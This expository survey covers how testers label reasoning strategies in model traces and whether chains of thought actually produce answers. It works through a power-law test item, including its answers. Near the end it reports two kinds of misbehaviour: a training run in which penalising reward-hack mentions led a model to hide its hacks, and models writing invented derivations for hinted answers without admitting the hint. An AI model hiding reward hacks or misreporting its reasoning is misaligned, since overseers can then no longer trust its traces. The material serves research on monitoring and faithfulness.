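| Neighbour-based answering | "The nearest reading is 7.99, at x = 3. The curve is flattening out, so I would take off about a third. y is roughly 5.3." | 7.99, reduced by a third that comes from no observation |
| No derivation | "This is a power law, and x = 8 is well past the last reading, so y must be small. y = 0.84." | 0.84, with no earlier number leading to it |

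The last trace gives the right answer, 0.84, which would be hard to guess. The model may have done the calculation without writing it down, or it may have seen the item before. "No derivation" therefore means that the strategy is unknown, and a tester should not count such traces as shortcuts.

A model can also state the right exponent in its trace and never use it. Suppose the second specimen began by calculating b = 2.30 from the first two observations, then continued as before to 7.99 × (3/8)² = 1.12. A scorer who searched for "2.3" would credit the model with recovery and blame its arithmetic for the wrong answer, but the arithmetic is correct and the answer is wrong because the model used an exponent of 2.

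In a milder version, the trace derives 2.30 and then computes 100 × 0.2031³ = 0.84. The final calculation again doesn't use 2.30, but the trace still counts as full recovery because 0.2031 is an equivalent value.

### Recomputing the answer from the stated parameter

A program can do part of this work on every trace:

1. Extract the constant and exponent that the trace settles on.
2. Compare them with the true values.
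3. Recompute the target from the extracted values.
4. Compare the result with the model's answer.

With a constant of 100, the check can produce these results:

| Stated exponent | Recomputed target | Model's answer | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Recovery followed by correct computation |
| 2.30 | 0.84 | 1.12 | The model did not use the exponent, or miscalculated |
| 2.20 | 1.03 | 1.03 | An error in recovery, then correct computation |
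| 2.00 | 1.56 | 0.84 | The answer came from somewhere else |
| None | None | 0.84 | The check does not apply |

The program needs the constant as well as the exponent. In the second specimen, an inverse-square curve through the observation at x = 3 has a constant of 7.99 × 9 = 71.9, and 71.9/64 is 1.12, which matches the model's answer. If the program assumed a constant of 100, it would compute 1.56 and wrongly report that the model had not applied its own law.

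Rounding can cause false alarms too. An exponent written to one decimal place can be off by as much as 0.05, which changes y at x = 8 by about 11%. A model that found 2.34, wrote "about 2.3" and calculated with the full value would appear inconsistent. The tester can widen the tolerance for such traces or have a person read them. If a trace contains several exponents, the program has to take the one used in the final calculation, which may not be the first.

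A match between the recomputed target and the answer is good evidence that the written steps are coherent, but it doesn't show where the exponent came from. A model that had memorized 2.3 from a published version of the item would pass. The labels are still necessary because full recovery requires deriving the exponent from the observations.

### Judging the rule that a model states

*A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to separate correct answers that rest on a general rule from those that don't. Each of its 1,054 puzzles shows examples of a hidden transformation of sequences, grids or cubes, and the model has to state the rule and apply it to a new input. In one puzzle, "CAT" becomes "LiHCa" because the rule replaces each letter with the symbol of the chemical element whose atomic number matches the letter's place in the alphabet.

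The classifier, GPT-5-mini, read each trace along with the true rule, the correct answer and the model's answer. It sorted correct answers into three groups:

- **Surface fitting:** flawed logic or pattern matching, with no valid general rule.
- **Inferior rule:** a rule that works but is too complicated or too specific.
- **True generalisation:** the simplest and most general rule.

A tester has to decide beforehand whether equivalent forms of a rule count as equal. In one example, [1, 2] becomes [2, 4] and [3, 4] becomes [6, 8]. The general rule is to double each element. Ma and colleagues consider "double the first element, then double the second" an inferior rule, but the two rules are equivalent for lists of two elements. Similarly, a strict classifier might label the factor of 0.2031 in the power-law item too specific because it refers only to doublings.

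To validate the labels, Ma and colleagues had a computer science undergraduate label 90 correct responses, 30 from each group, without seeing the classifier's labels. The student's labels matched the classifier's on 76 responses, or 84.4%. With equal groups, chance agreement is one third, so kappa is (0.844 − 0.333)/0.667 = 0.77. The earlier example had almost the same raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.5. For 90 wrong answers, which the classifier sorted by type of error, the labels matched on 75 and kappa was 0.75.

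This supports the labels reasonably well, but with only one annotator, we can't tell whether two people would agree. Sampling error alone leaves a range of about 76% to 91% around the 84.4%, so small differences between models in the share of true generalisation would mean little. GPT-5-mini was also one of the fourteen models tested, so it classified its own traces.

Ma and colleagues report that many correct answers came from surface fitting or an inferior rule. Some of those labels may be unfair, because their validation method does not guarantee that only one rule fits a puzzle's examples. They required each rule to have an inverse program that recovers the input from the output, which only ensures that different inputs give different outputs. The solver described earlier would catch ambiguous puzzles, because it searches for other answers consistent with the observations.

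The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 40.9% of the puzzles. On a subset of 108 puzzles, it scored 39.8%, compared with 68.5% for five doctoral students in computer science and 25.2% for five undergraduates from other fields. Ma and colleagues attribute most errors in every model to a failure to find the rule. But they also report a "collapse rate" of 39.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. If that is a share of all its answers, about two thirds of its errors came from reasoning that broke down or produced nothing usable. A labelling scheme needs a separate category for these errors, since they are not evidence of any strategy.

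Changing a puzzle's symbols can partly check the strategy labels without relying on a reader's judgment. When letters replaced the digits in puzzles that depend only on structure, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 41.3% to 23.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 34.2% to 32.5%. If a model's traces contain the general rule but its answers are often wrong once the symbols change, the label "true generalisation" is doubtful.

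### Prescribing the steps

Traces are easier to label if the prompt specifies what they should contain. *FireWorldBench* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this in one part of its benchmark, which has 9,074 questions in total about 520 fires, most of them simulated. The prompt asks the model to state the relevant observations, the hidden physical state, the mechanism and the consequence, in that order. In one case, the observations are that soot reaches a ceiling and the area of poor visibility spreads sideways. The hidden state is a growing layer of smoke, the mechanism is hot gas that rises until the ceiling forces it outwards, and the consequence is that visibility nearby will get worse.

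Chen and colleagues tested the prompt on four small models, each with about 8 billion weights, and compared it with the standard prompt and with fine-tuning on fire data:

| Model | Standard prompt | Four steps | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 32.2% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.4% | 35.7% | 40.8% |
| InternVL3 8B | 25.1% | 28.2% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 29.2% | 31.8% | 41.0% |

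The four steps raised accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points, while fine-tuning, which prescribed no steps, raised it by 7 to 12. This suggests that missing knowledge of fires limited these models' accuracy more than disorganized reasoning did.

These scores are based only on the final answers. Chen and colleagues kept the traces for inspection but did not validate any labels for them. Their experts reviewed the questions and reference answers for 300 items, accepting 96.7% of the reference answers and 99.0% of the reference mechanisms. The answer key is therefore sound, but the review did not test how reliably a reader could classify a model's reasoning.

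A separate part of the benchmark scores written explanations. On reports about real fires reconstructed from sensor records, GPT-5.6-Luna averaged 56% for citing the right evidence but 27% for explaining the mechanism. The mechanism score is the share of the reference explanation's words that appear in the model's explanation, so a correct paraphrase can score badly. A search for "2.3" that misses 0.2031 has the same weakness. Across the simulated fires, the average mechanism score was 46% in transport settings and 22% to 25% in the others, while accuracy varied only between 41% and 47%. Chen and colleagues interpret the gap in mechanism scores as a difference in understanding, but differences in the wording of the reference answers could also produce it.

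Prescribing steps can also change the model's strategy, just as asking for the parameter can. If the model is told to give the observations, the exponent, the law and then the target for the power-law item, nearly every trace will look like full recovery. To find the model's usual strategy, testers should label traces from an open prompt and use the prescribed steps only as a comparison on the same items.

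### How well readers predict behaviour

Readers can agree with each other and still be wrong about the model. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues therefore compared readers' judgements with the model's behaviour. They built nine tasks in which a method must predict something about a model from its reasoning or, in one task, from a conversation. Most of the labels come from running the model many times and recording what it does.

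In one task close to identifying a strategy, Qwen3-32B answers multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." The method must determine from one trace whether the model deferred to the professor or would have chosen B anyway. To label the traces, Ivanova and colleagues ran each question 50 times with the hint and 50 times without it. If the hint greatly increased the share of answers that matched it, they labelled the matching traces as deferential.

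The readers were versions of GPT-5.2 with different prompts. Ivanova and colleagues compared them with probes, which use the model's internal activity, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies. A method's score is the share of positive cases it identifies multiplied by the share of negative cases it identifies. Guessing at random scores 0.25, and giving everything the same label scores 0.

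On questions like those used to develop the methods, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 without any examples, equivalent to getting about 88% of each kind right. On questions about everyday physical problems, it scored 0.46, equivalent to about 68% of each kind, while the best probe scored 0.67. The best probe or word-frequency classifier beat the best GPT-5.2 reader on six of the nine tasks.

GPT-5.2 did worst at predicting whether Qwen was about to stop reasoning. Qwen was about to stop in half the cases, but the readers that Ivanova and colleagues tuned on other subjects predicted a stop in at least 93% of cases. Counting words worked much better, so the text did contain usable evidence. It may have contained little for other tasks. For example, no method did much better than chance at recognising whether a trace led to the model's usual answer or to a rarer one.

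These tasks are harder than labelling power-law traces, where the evidence is often an explicit number, but they are a better guide to influences that a trace doesn't mention, such as a half-remembered answer. Ivanova and colleagues tested only one reader model, at medium reasoning effort, so a stronger reader or a better prompt might improve the results.

Work on the tasks also showed several ways a classifier can succeed without identifying the strategy. In an early version of the professor task, some hints pointed to wrong answers, so GPT-5.2 separated the two kinds of trace almost perfectly, often just by checking whether the answer was right. The power-law item has the same weakness, since anyone who has calculated the shortcuts in advance can recognize the inverse-square law from an answer of 1.12. To measure what the trace adds, a tester can have a second classifier label the same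 items from the answers alone.

Uncertainty is another confounder. In a similar task, users stated an opinion before asking a question, and their opinions changed Qwen's answers mostly when it was uncertain. A measure of its uncertainty alone separated deferential from independent traces fairly well, so a classifier that seems to detect deference could be detecting uncertainty instead. Length can also be a confounder, because a trace that derives an exponent is usually longer than one that assumes it. Ivanova and colleagues matched positive and negative cases by length in several of their tasks, and a tester who trains a classifier on labelled traces should do the same.

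### Finding strategies without a list

A list written in advance may omit a strategy that nobody thought of. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, treat the strategy itself as a hidden parameter and try to recover it from the model's output:

p(y | x) = ∫ r(z | x) g(y | x, z) dz

Here x is a problem, y is a written solution and z is the strategy. The function r gives the probability of each strategy given the problem, and g gives the probability of each solution given the strategy. This has the same form as the posterior predictive, with a strategy in place of the exponent.

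Standard training of such a system fails because the original language model already predicts its own solutions well, so the new system can copy it and leave z unused. Altabaa and Lafferty therefore gave more weight to the points in a solution where the original model's predictions are uncertain, since the choice of strategy tends to appear there. For instance, a model can solve 3x + 6 = 21 by subtracting first and writing 3x = 15, or by dividing first and writing x + 2 = 7. After that choice, most of the remaining text is predictable.

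Altabaa and Lafferty tested the method on six kinds of problem, including sorting, addition and linear equations, with three strategies for each. A program identified the strategy in each solution, but the training did not use those labels. To check that each value of the latent variable z had a stable meaning, they applied the same value to two problems of the same kind and recorded how often the solutions used the same strategy. Their method and standard training both produced valid solutions, but z corresponded to consistent strategies only with their method. Putting the extra weight on predictable text instead made the strategies less consistent.

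So far the method has been tested only under favourable conditions. The language models had at most 1.5 billion weights and had first trained on solutions that followed the known strategies in equal proportions. The same value of z could also stand for different strategies in different kinds of problem, so a person would still have to read examples and name the strategies found. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so for a commercial model the practical substitute is to read the traces labelled "other", add a category if several share a strategy, and then relabel the whole batch.

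### When only a summary is available

Some providers show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace. A summary of the first specimen might be "I fitted a power law to the data and evaluated it at x = 8." That would also be an acceptable summary of the second specimen, because the inverse-square law is a power law too. The summary omits the numbers that distinguish the two, so the recomputation check has nothing to extract.

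A tester can ask the model to include its exponent and final calculation in the visible answer. This reveals the numbers, but it also tells the model which steps to take, and the model may write the explanation after settling on an answer. Models with downloadable weights are better for studying strategies because the tester can save all of the model's output.

If the model being tested provides only summaries of its reasoning, the tester can estimate how much they leave out. The tester takes full traces from an open model, has a language model summarise them, and gives the full and summarised versions to different readers to label by strategy. If the labels often differ, summaries are too unreliable for classifying strategies on that item. Summaries with too little detail should have their own category, because labelling them "no derivation" would wrongly imply that the model had not written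 one.

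## Testing whether the chain of thought produced the answer

A trace is faithful if it reports the process that produced the answer. In *The Curse of CoT*, models often gave right answers after stating wrong rules, which is one reason to doubt that traces are faithful. A trace can also contain a correct derivation of the exponent even though the model reached its answer some other way.

In the best-known example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, as it added 36 and 59. Two processes ran in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, using an internal signal for adding something near 36 to something near 60, while the other determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two results gave 95. But when asked how it got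 the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, use this case to show that readers cannot detect some shortcuts from the text. The school method is valid and gives 95, so a reader has no reason to doubt the explanation. The case is limited, though, because the model wrote its explanation after the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model processes it while producing the answer, so the written steps can affect the result, and a tester can check by experiment whether they do.

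### Four tests on the power-law item

Suppose a trace derives an exponent of 2.30, like the specimen of full recovery, and ends with 0.84 at x = 8. The tester can change the trace, shorten it, remove it or change the observations:

| Test | If the answer depends on the written exponent | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Change 2.30 to 2.00 in the trace | 1.56 | 0.84 |
| Cut the trace before the exponent | A wrong answer | 0.84 |
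| Require direct answering | A wrong answer | 0.84 |
| Use observations from a curve with exponent 2.7 | The trace gives 2.70 and the answer is 0.36 | The trace still gives 2.30, but the answer is 0.36 |

Each result has at least one other explanation. Answers also vary between runs, so the tester should repeat every test and regenerate the ending of some unedited traces for comparison.

#### Changing the exponent

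The tester replaces the exponent 2.30 with 2.00, deletes everything after it and has the model continue from there. A model that uses the written exponent will compute 100 × 8^(−2) = 1.56. The tester must be able to write the start of the model's reasoning, which usually requires a model with downloadable weights.

If the answer stays at 0.84, the model may have corrected the edit. The observations are still in the prompt, so it can notice that 2.00 doesn't fit them, derive 2.30 again and compute the answer from that. This would be recovery followed by computation, but the tester would record that the trace made no difference. Sometimes the correction appears in the text, but the model could also make it without writing it down. The edit should at least be consistent. Changing only the result would leave the line "b = ln(100/20.31)/ln 2 = 2.00", which is plainly false, so the tester should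 also remove the derivation.

An answer of 1.56 is also ambiguous, because the inverse-square law gives 1.56 from the first observation, and the edit may only have led the model to apply that law. Changing the exponent to 2.60 avoids this problem, because the answer should then be 0.45, which no familiar law gives. Even so, the test shows only that a written exponent can determine the answer. In the original run, the model might have reached 0.84 before it wrote 2.30.

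#### Cutting the trace

Here the tester stops the trace before the exponent appears and asks for the answer immediately. If the model still answers 0.84, it didn't need the rest of the text. The cut should come before the trace first uses the observation at x = 2. A trace that stops after "b = ln(100/20.31)/ln 2" lacks only the result of the division, and one that has already calculated 0.2031 contains the exponent in another form.

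A wrong answer may mean only that the model can't raise 8 to the power of −2.3 without writing out the steps. As a control, the tester can cut another copy of the trace just after the exponent, 2.30. If the model fails after this cut too, its failure after the earlier cut is no evidence that it needed the exponent.

#### Requiring direct answering

If the model answers 0.84 without writing a trace, it can do both steps internally. It may still rely on a trace when it writes one, just as people who can multiply in their heads may still rely on what they put on paper.

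If the model fails when it answers directly, writing a chain of thought helped, but writing out the exponent may not have been the reason. Every extra token gives the model more computation before it has to answer, whatever the token means. To check for this effect, the tester can put meaningless text, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. If the model then succeeds, the extra computation was enough.

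#### Changing the observations

With an exponent of 2.7, the observations at x = 2 and x = 3 become 15.39 and 5.15. If the trace still gives the exponent as 2.30 but the answer is 0.36, the stated exponent did not produce the answer. If neither the stated exponent nor the answer changes, the model has probably memorised the item.

If the exponent in the trace and the final answer both change correctly when the observations change, both depend on the observations, but the answer may not depend on the exponent. The model could start with 100 and multiply by 0.1539 three times internally, and work out 2.70 separately for the trace. Changing the observations tests whether the exponent comes from the data, and editing the exponent in the trace tests whether the answer comes from the exponent. Both tests are needed to show that the model recovered the exponent and then used it to compute the answer.

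### Edited steps and task difficulty

How often models follow an edited step depends heavily on the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Some errors were changed numbers or operations. Others were confident wrong answers, rejections of the right answer, reversed conclusions, false analogies or denials of fact.

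The main model was Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and the experiment produced 21,238 continuations:

| Questions | Accuracy without edits | Continuations that followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BBH (harder reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu conclude that written steps matter more as a task approaches the limit of what the model can do. Their edits to school mathematics had all changed numbers or operations, while their edits to the other two sets had changed text, so they tested other combinations of edit type and problem set. Text edits to school mathematics misled the model 6.5% of the time, but edited numbers in a hard set of multi-step arithmetic problems misled it 64.5% of the time. The size of the numerical change made a difference of at most 4 percentage points.

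The statistical analysis attributes 98.8% of the variation it explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of edit. But the type of edit mattered more in the hard arithmetic problems, where the model followed 64.5% of edited numbers and only 18.6% of text edits. Changing the exponent in the power-law item is an edit to a number in an arithmetic problem, so it should have more effect than a false remark elsewhere in the trace.

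Errors placed a quarter of the way through the trace misled the model 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through. A tester comparing models should therefore edit the same step in each model's trace.

#### Telling a correction from an ignored edit

A language model judged whether each continuation that avoided the error had corrected it explicitly or silently passed over it. The share it labelled as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on which of four prompts it was given. Two people independently labelled 500 continuations and agreed in every case on whether the continuation followed the error. Counts of followed errors are therefore much more reliable than counts of corrections.

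The automatic labels are sometimes wrong, however. The two people who checked them found that 40% of a small sample of BBH answers marked wrong were correct. In a random sample, they put the share of followed errors at 24% for BBH, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. Their figures were 15% for MMLU and 0% for school mathematics, so the order of the three did not change.

Llama 3.1 8B showed the same overall pattern, following 12.4% of errors in school mathematics and 65.5% on BBH. A 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs) followed only 2.7% to 16.8%. Training on long reasoning seems to have taught it to check its steps. A reasoning model that resists an edited exponent may therefore be using its trace carefully rather than ignoring it. Jia and Mu did not test models larger than 9 billion weights.

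### When the answer settles

Researchers can look inside the model for the moment the answer forms, instead of editing the trace. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), Li, Yang and colleagues did this for nine open models on seven reasoning benchmarks. They used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal activity into probabilities for the next token, to record the probability of the correct answer after each written step. They counted the model as committed to the answer once this probability exceeded 0.3, and also checked whether the answer had appeared in the text yet.

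A step is aligned if the internal reading and the text agree on whether the model has reached the answer. Suppose a trace has ten steps and first gives the answer in the tenth, but the internal probability passes 0.3 at the sixth. Steps six to nine are misaligned, so alignment is 60%. The average across all models and benchmarks was 61.9%. Alignment varied much more between benchmarks than between models. It ranged from 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of logic problems to 4.4% for Qwen2.5 32B on a set of planning problems.

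In 58.0% of the mismatches, the internal reading had almost stopped changing while the model kept writing what looked like reasoning. Replacing the text of such steps with text from elsewhere left accuracy unchanged, while replacing other steps lowered it. Cutting the trace at a step where the reading had almost stopped changing gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step.

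The comparison of cuts is less striking than it sounds, because a random cut can fall before the answer has formed, when the model still needs the text. Both results show that the model can do without much of the text after that point, but they are little evidence about the text before it. On the power-law item, a model might settle on 0.84 as soon as it has written the exponent, 2.30, and then spend another five lines on the arithmetic. Those lines would count as misaligned even if writing the exponent had produced the answer. The useful comparison is whether the model settles on 0.84 before or after it writes the exponent.

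The reading tracks only the correct answer, so it can't show when a model commits to a wrong one. With four answer options, a threshold of 0.3 is barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing, although Li and colleagues report similar results for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. The method also handles single-letter answers better than an answer like 0.84, which may take several tokens.

Across the 35 combinations of model and benchmark that allowed the comparison, chains of thought tended to improve accuracy more where alignment was lower (a correlation of −0.42). The planning problems account for much of this relationship, and the rank correlation was not statistically significant. The pattern is still consistent with the text helping a model reach the answer without showing when the model reached it.

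### Right answers with invalid steps

Each written step is easier to check when a program can list the quantities the solution requires. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses iGSM, a generator of school-style word problems that supplies this list. A typical problem is to find how many organs are in a salt marsh, given the number of manatees there and the number of organs of each type in a manatee. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so the numbers start again from 0 after 22.

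Puduppully and colleagues trained small models (124 million weights each) on correct, minimal solutions to problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on harder problems. A program checked whether each quantity in a trace was defined, came from the right inputs and had the right value, and whether the trace ended with the requested quantity.

At 15 operations, only 0.5% of correct answers had an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces, and 384 of those traces passed every check of form and arithmetic. Nearly all of the 384 had a step that used the wrong inputs, which a reader could detect only by comparing the trace with the problem. Most of the other 366 were too garbled for the program to read.

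Some correct answers with invalid traces are luck. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so 0 is a common answer, and always guessing it scores about 15%. Of the 4,096 problems with 23 operations, the model solved 1,626 with a valid trace. It got 750 of the other 2,470 right, or 30%, which is about twice the score from always guessing 0. The rest of these correct answers probably include some with harmless mistakes in the trace, such as using the wrong quantity when it happens to have the right value.

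#### Training on damaged traces

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on altered traces, to find out which features of a trace help:

| Traces used in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
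| Taken from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model trained on traces from other problems learned to write irrelevant solutions, yet it still correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar length. Most of its successes were on short problems, which it could evidently solve without relying on the written trace. A tester who looked only at easy problems would see high accuracy and fluent traces, even though the two were unconnected.

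The content of the traces mattered a great deal on longer problems. At 20 operations, the model trained on correct traces scored 83.3%, and the model without traces scored 18.0%. The model trained with 10% of the sentences scrambled did as well as the one trained on correct traces, even though it never wrote a valid trace. But most of each trace was still readable, so this is only weak evidence that meaning is unimportant.

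A trace can also include steps because training made them habitual. All the training problems asked for the final quantity in the chain of calculations. When the researchers asked about an earlier quantity instead, the models sometimes included steps that only the original question needed. In a version with more irrelevant information, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6% at 20 operations. A tester could similarly ask for y at x = 2, which the prompt already gives. If the model still derives the exponent first, it may do so out of routine, whatever the question.

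The models were tiny and trained on only one kind of problem, so the percentages don't transfer to commercial systems. But the study shows that a model can produce invalid traces alongside correct answers without being trained to deceive, and that invalid traces become more common on problems outside the training range.

### What models infer without writing

Models can do more than one step without writing, which complicates the use of direct answering as a test. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes another part of the research on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model internally identified Texas and then produced Austin. When the researchers replaced the internal signals for Texas with those for California, it produced Sacramento. This resembles editing the exponent in a trace, except that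 the intermediate value existed only inside the model.

How well models answer without stating an intermediate value depends on what that value is. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) tested 41 models on questions that join two facts. One type asks for the national anthem of the country where a university is located, and another asks for the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a person was born. The models had to answer without stating the country or the year.

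Yang and colleagues had to rule out simple association. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might answer "United States" because she is American. The researchers therefore searched 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together. They also counted only questions for which the model knew both facts separately.

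Without a chain of thought, the best models answered about 80% correctly when the intermediate value was a country, but 5% when it was a year. Only 166 of the 7,232 questions involved a country, so the 80% is less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. With a chain of thought, performance was much higher and more even across types of intermediate value.

Newer models are better at answering multi-step questions about numbers without written reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Without writing any reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions, while GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered 9.7% and 3.9%. Every model was at or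 near chance on four-step questions.

Those Gemini scores come from prompts with meaningless filler text, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. Without the filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-step questions and 18% on three-step ones, so the direct-answering test needs a control with filler.

The figures are somewhat uncertain because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's response himself and marked any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. He notes a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without his being able to see it, which would make the scores too high. The unusual procedure may also have made them too low.

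He also tested prompts that included a table of all the relevant facts for each step, which is closer to a latent-variable recovery test because the data are supplied. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-step and three-step question and more than 75% of four-step questions. The model only had to look up matching entries, which is easier than fitting an exponent.

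The power-law item has two steps. If a model can do both internally, it could produce the same trace, with an exponent of 2.30, in two ways. It may calculate the exponent in writing and use it to get the answer, or it may find the answer internally and write a derivation that fits.

Testers can make the answer harder to compute without a written chain of thought, for example by asking for y at x = 7 instead of x = 8. At x = 8, a model can cube 0.2031, but 7 is not a product of twos and threes, so there is no similarly simple way to get the answer of 1.14. Adding a second hidden parameter or requiring several dependent calculations should also help. The tester has to confirm the effect for each model, since a target that one model can't compute internally may be easy for its successor.

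### Training that hides shortcuts

Training can also change what a model writes about its methods. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacks was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are solutions that earn a good grade without doing the task as intended. The run did not contribute to any released model.

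Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose main figures Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, found that hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

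If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46 and the mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80. On that assumption, the penalty mostly added unmentioned hacks and removed few of the mentioned ones. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The same could happen with the shortcuts in a recovery test. A developer who penalised every trace that mentioned the inverse-square law might get a model that writes out an exponent of 2.30 and still uses the law. A strategy count based on traces would improve even though the model's behaviour hadn't changed. Outside testers rarely know what a developer rewarded, so it is risky to compare the share of "recalled law" labels before and after training without also running tests that change the trace or the observations.

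### The dispute over faithfulness

Barez and colleagues conclude from the evidence that a trace alone is not an adequate explanation. They say that for a trace to be faithful, each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, and the trace must include every important cause. They also expect the reasoning to be sound, although a faithful trace can include a mistake the model made.

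Prompts that hint at an answer provide evidence that the chain of thought doesn't always produce it. Models often adopt the hinted answer and write a derivation for it without mentioning the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, a model wrote a calculation that ended in 4. Researchers who examined its internal computation found that it had worked backwards from the hint, inventing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

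Whether the chain of thought produced the answer matters because many people rely on traces as explanations. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and estimated that 21.7% depended on traces reflecting what the model did. But they acknowledge that tests with hints can exaggerate how unfaithful traces are. A trace that doesn't mention a hint is incomplete, but other steps in it may still have contributed to the answer.

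Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should assume by default that reasoning happens in a model's internal states. His evidence includes studies in which those states showed whether an answer would be right before the text did, and others in which changing a few internal signals improved reasoning without a written chain. He says this assumption could turn out to be wrong and does not hold for every task.

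One reason to think traces contribute to the answer is that a transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can do before it produces the next token. Writing a result down makes it available for later steps. If a problem needs more successive steps than the model can do internally, some of the work has to pass through the text. This fits the results on the longer word problems, where the model trained on correct traces did far better than the model without traces, and on the hard arithmetic problems, where editing a number in the trace usually changed the answer.

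Wang accepts that traces can be informative under these conditions. He also cites safety research that found traces more useful for monitoring when a harmful task requires complex step-by-step work, because the model then can't act first and invent a justification afterwards. But a model that needs to write something doesn't necessarily need to write a readable account of its reasoning. For example, filler improved Gemini 3 Pro's scores even though it described no reasoning.

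Wang asks for experiments that hold the amount of computation fixed and change only the meaning of the trace, to show that its content matters. Changing a relevant step should change the answer, and meaningless text of the same length should not help as much. Both comparisons can be run on the power-law item. Suppose a model gives the right target on 5% of items when it answers directly, 8% with filler and 95% with a trace. Suppose also that when the exponent in the trace is edited, the answer matches the edited value 90% of the time, including for unfamiliar values such as 2.60, and that when the observations change, the exponent in the trace changes accordingly. The model's success would then be hard to explain without the exponent in its trace. If the same model scored 85% when it answered directly, an identical trace would be much weaker evidence, because the model could usually have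 reached the answer without it.
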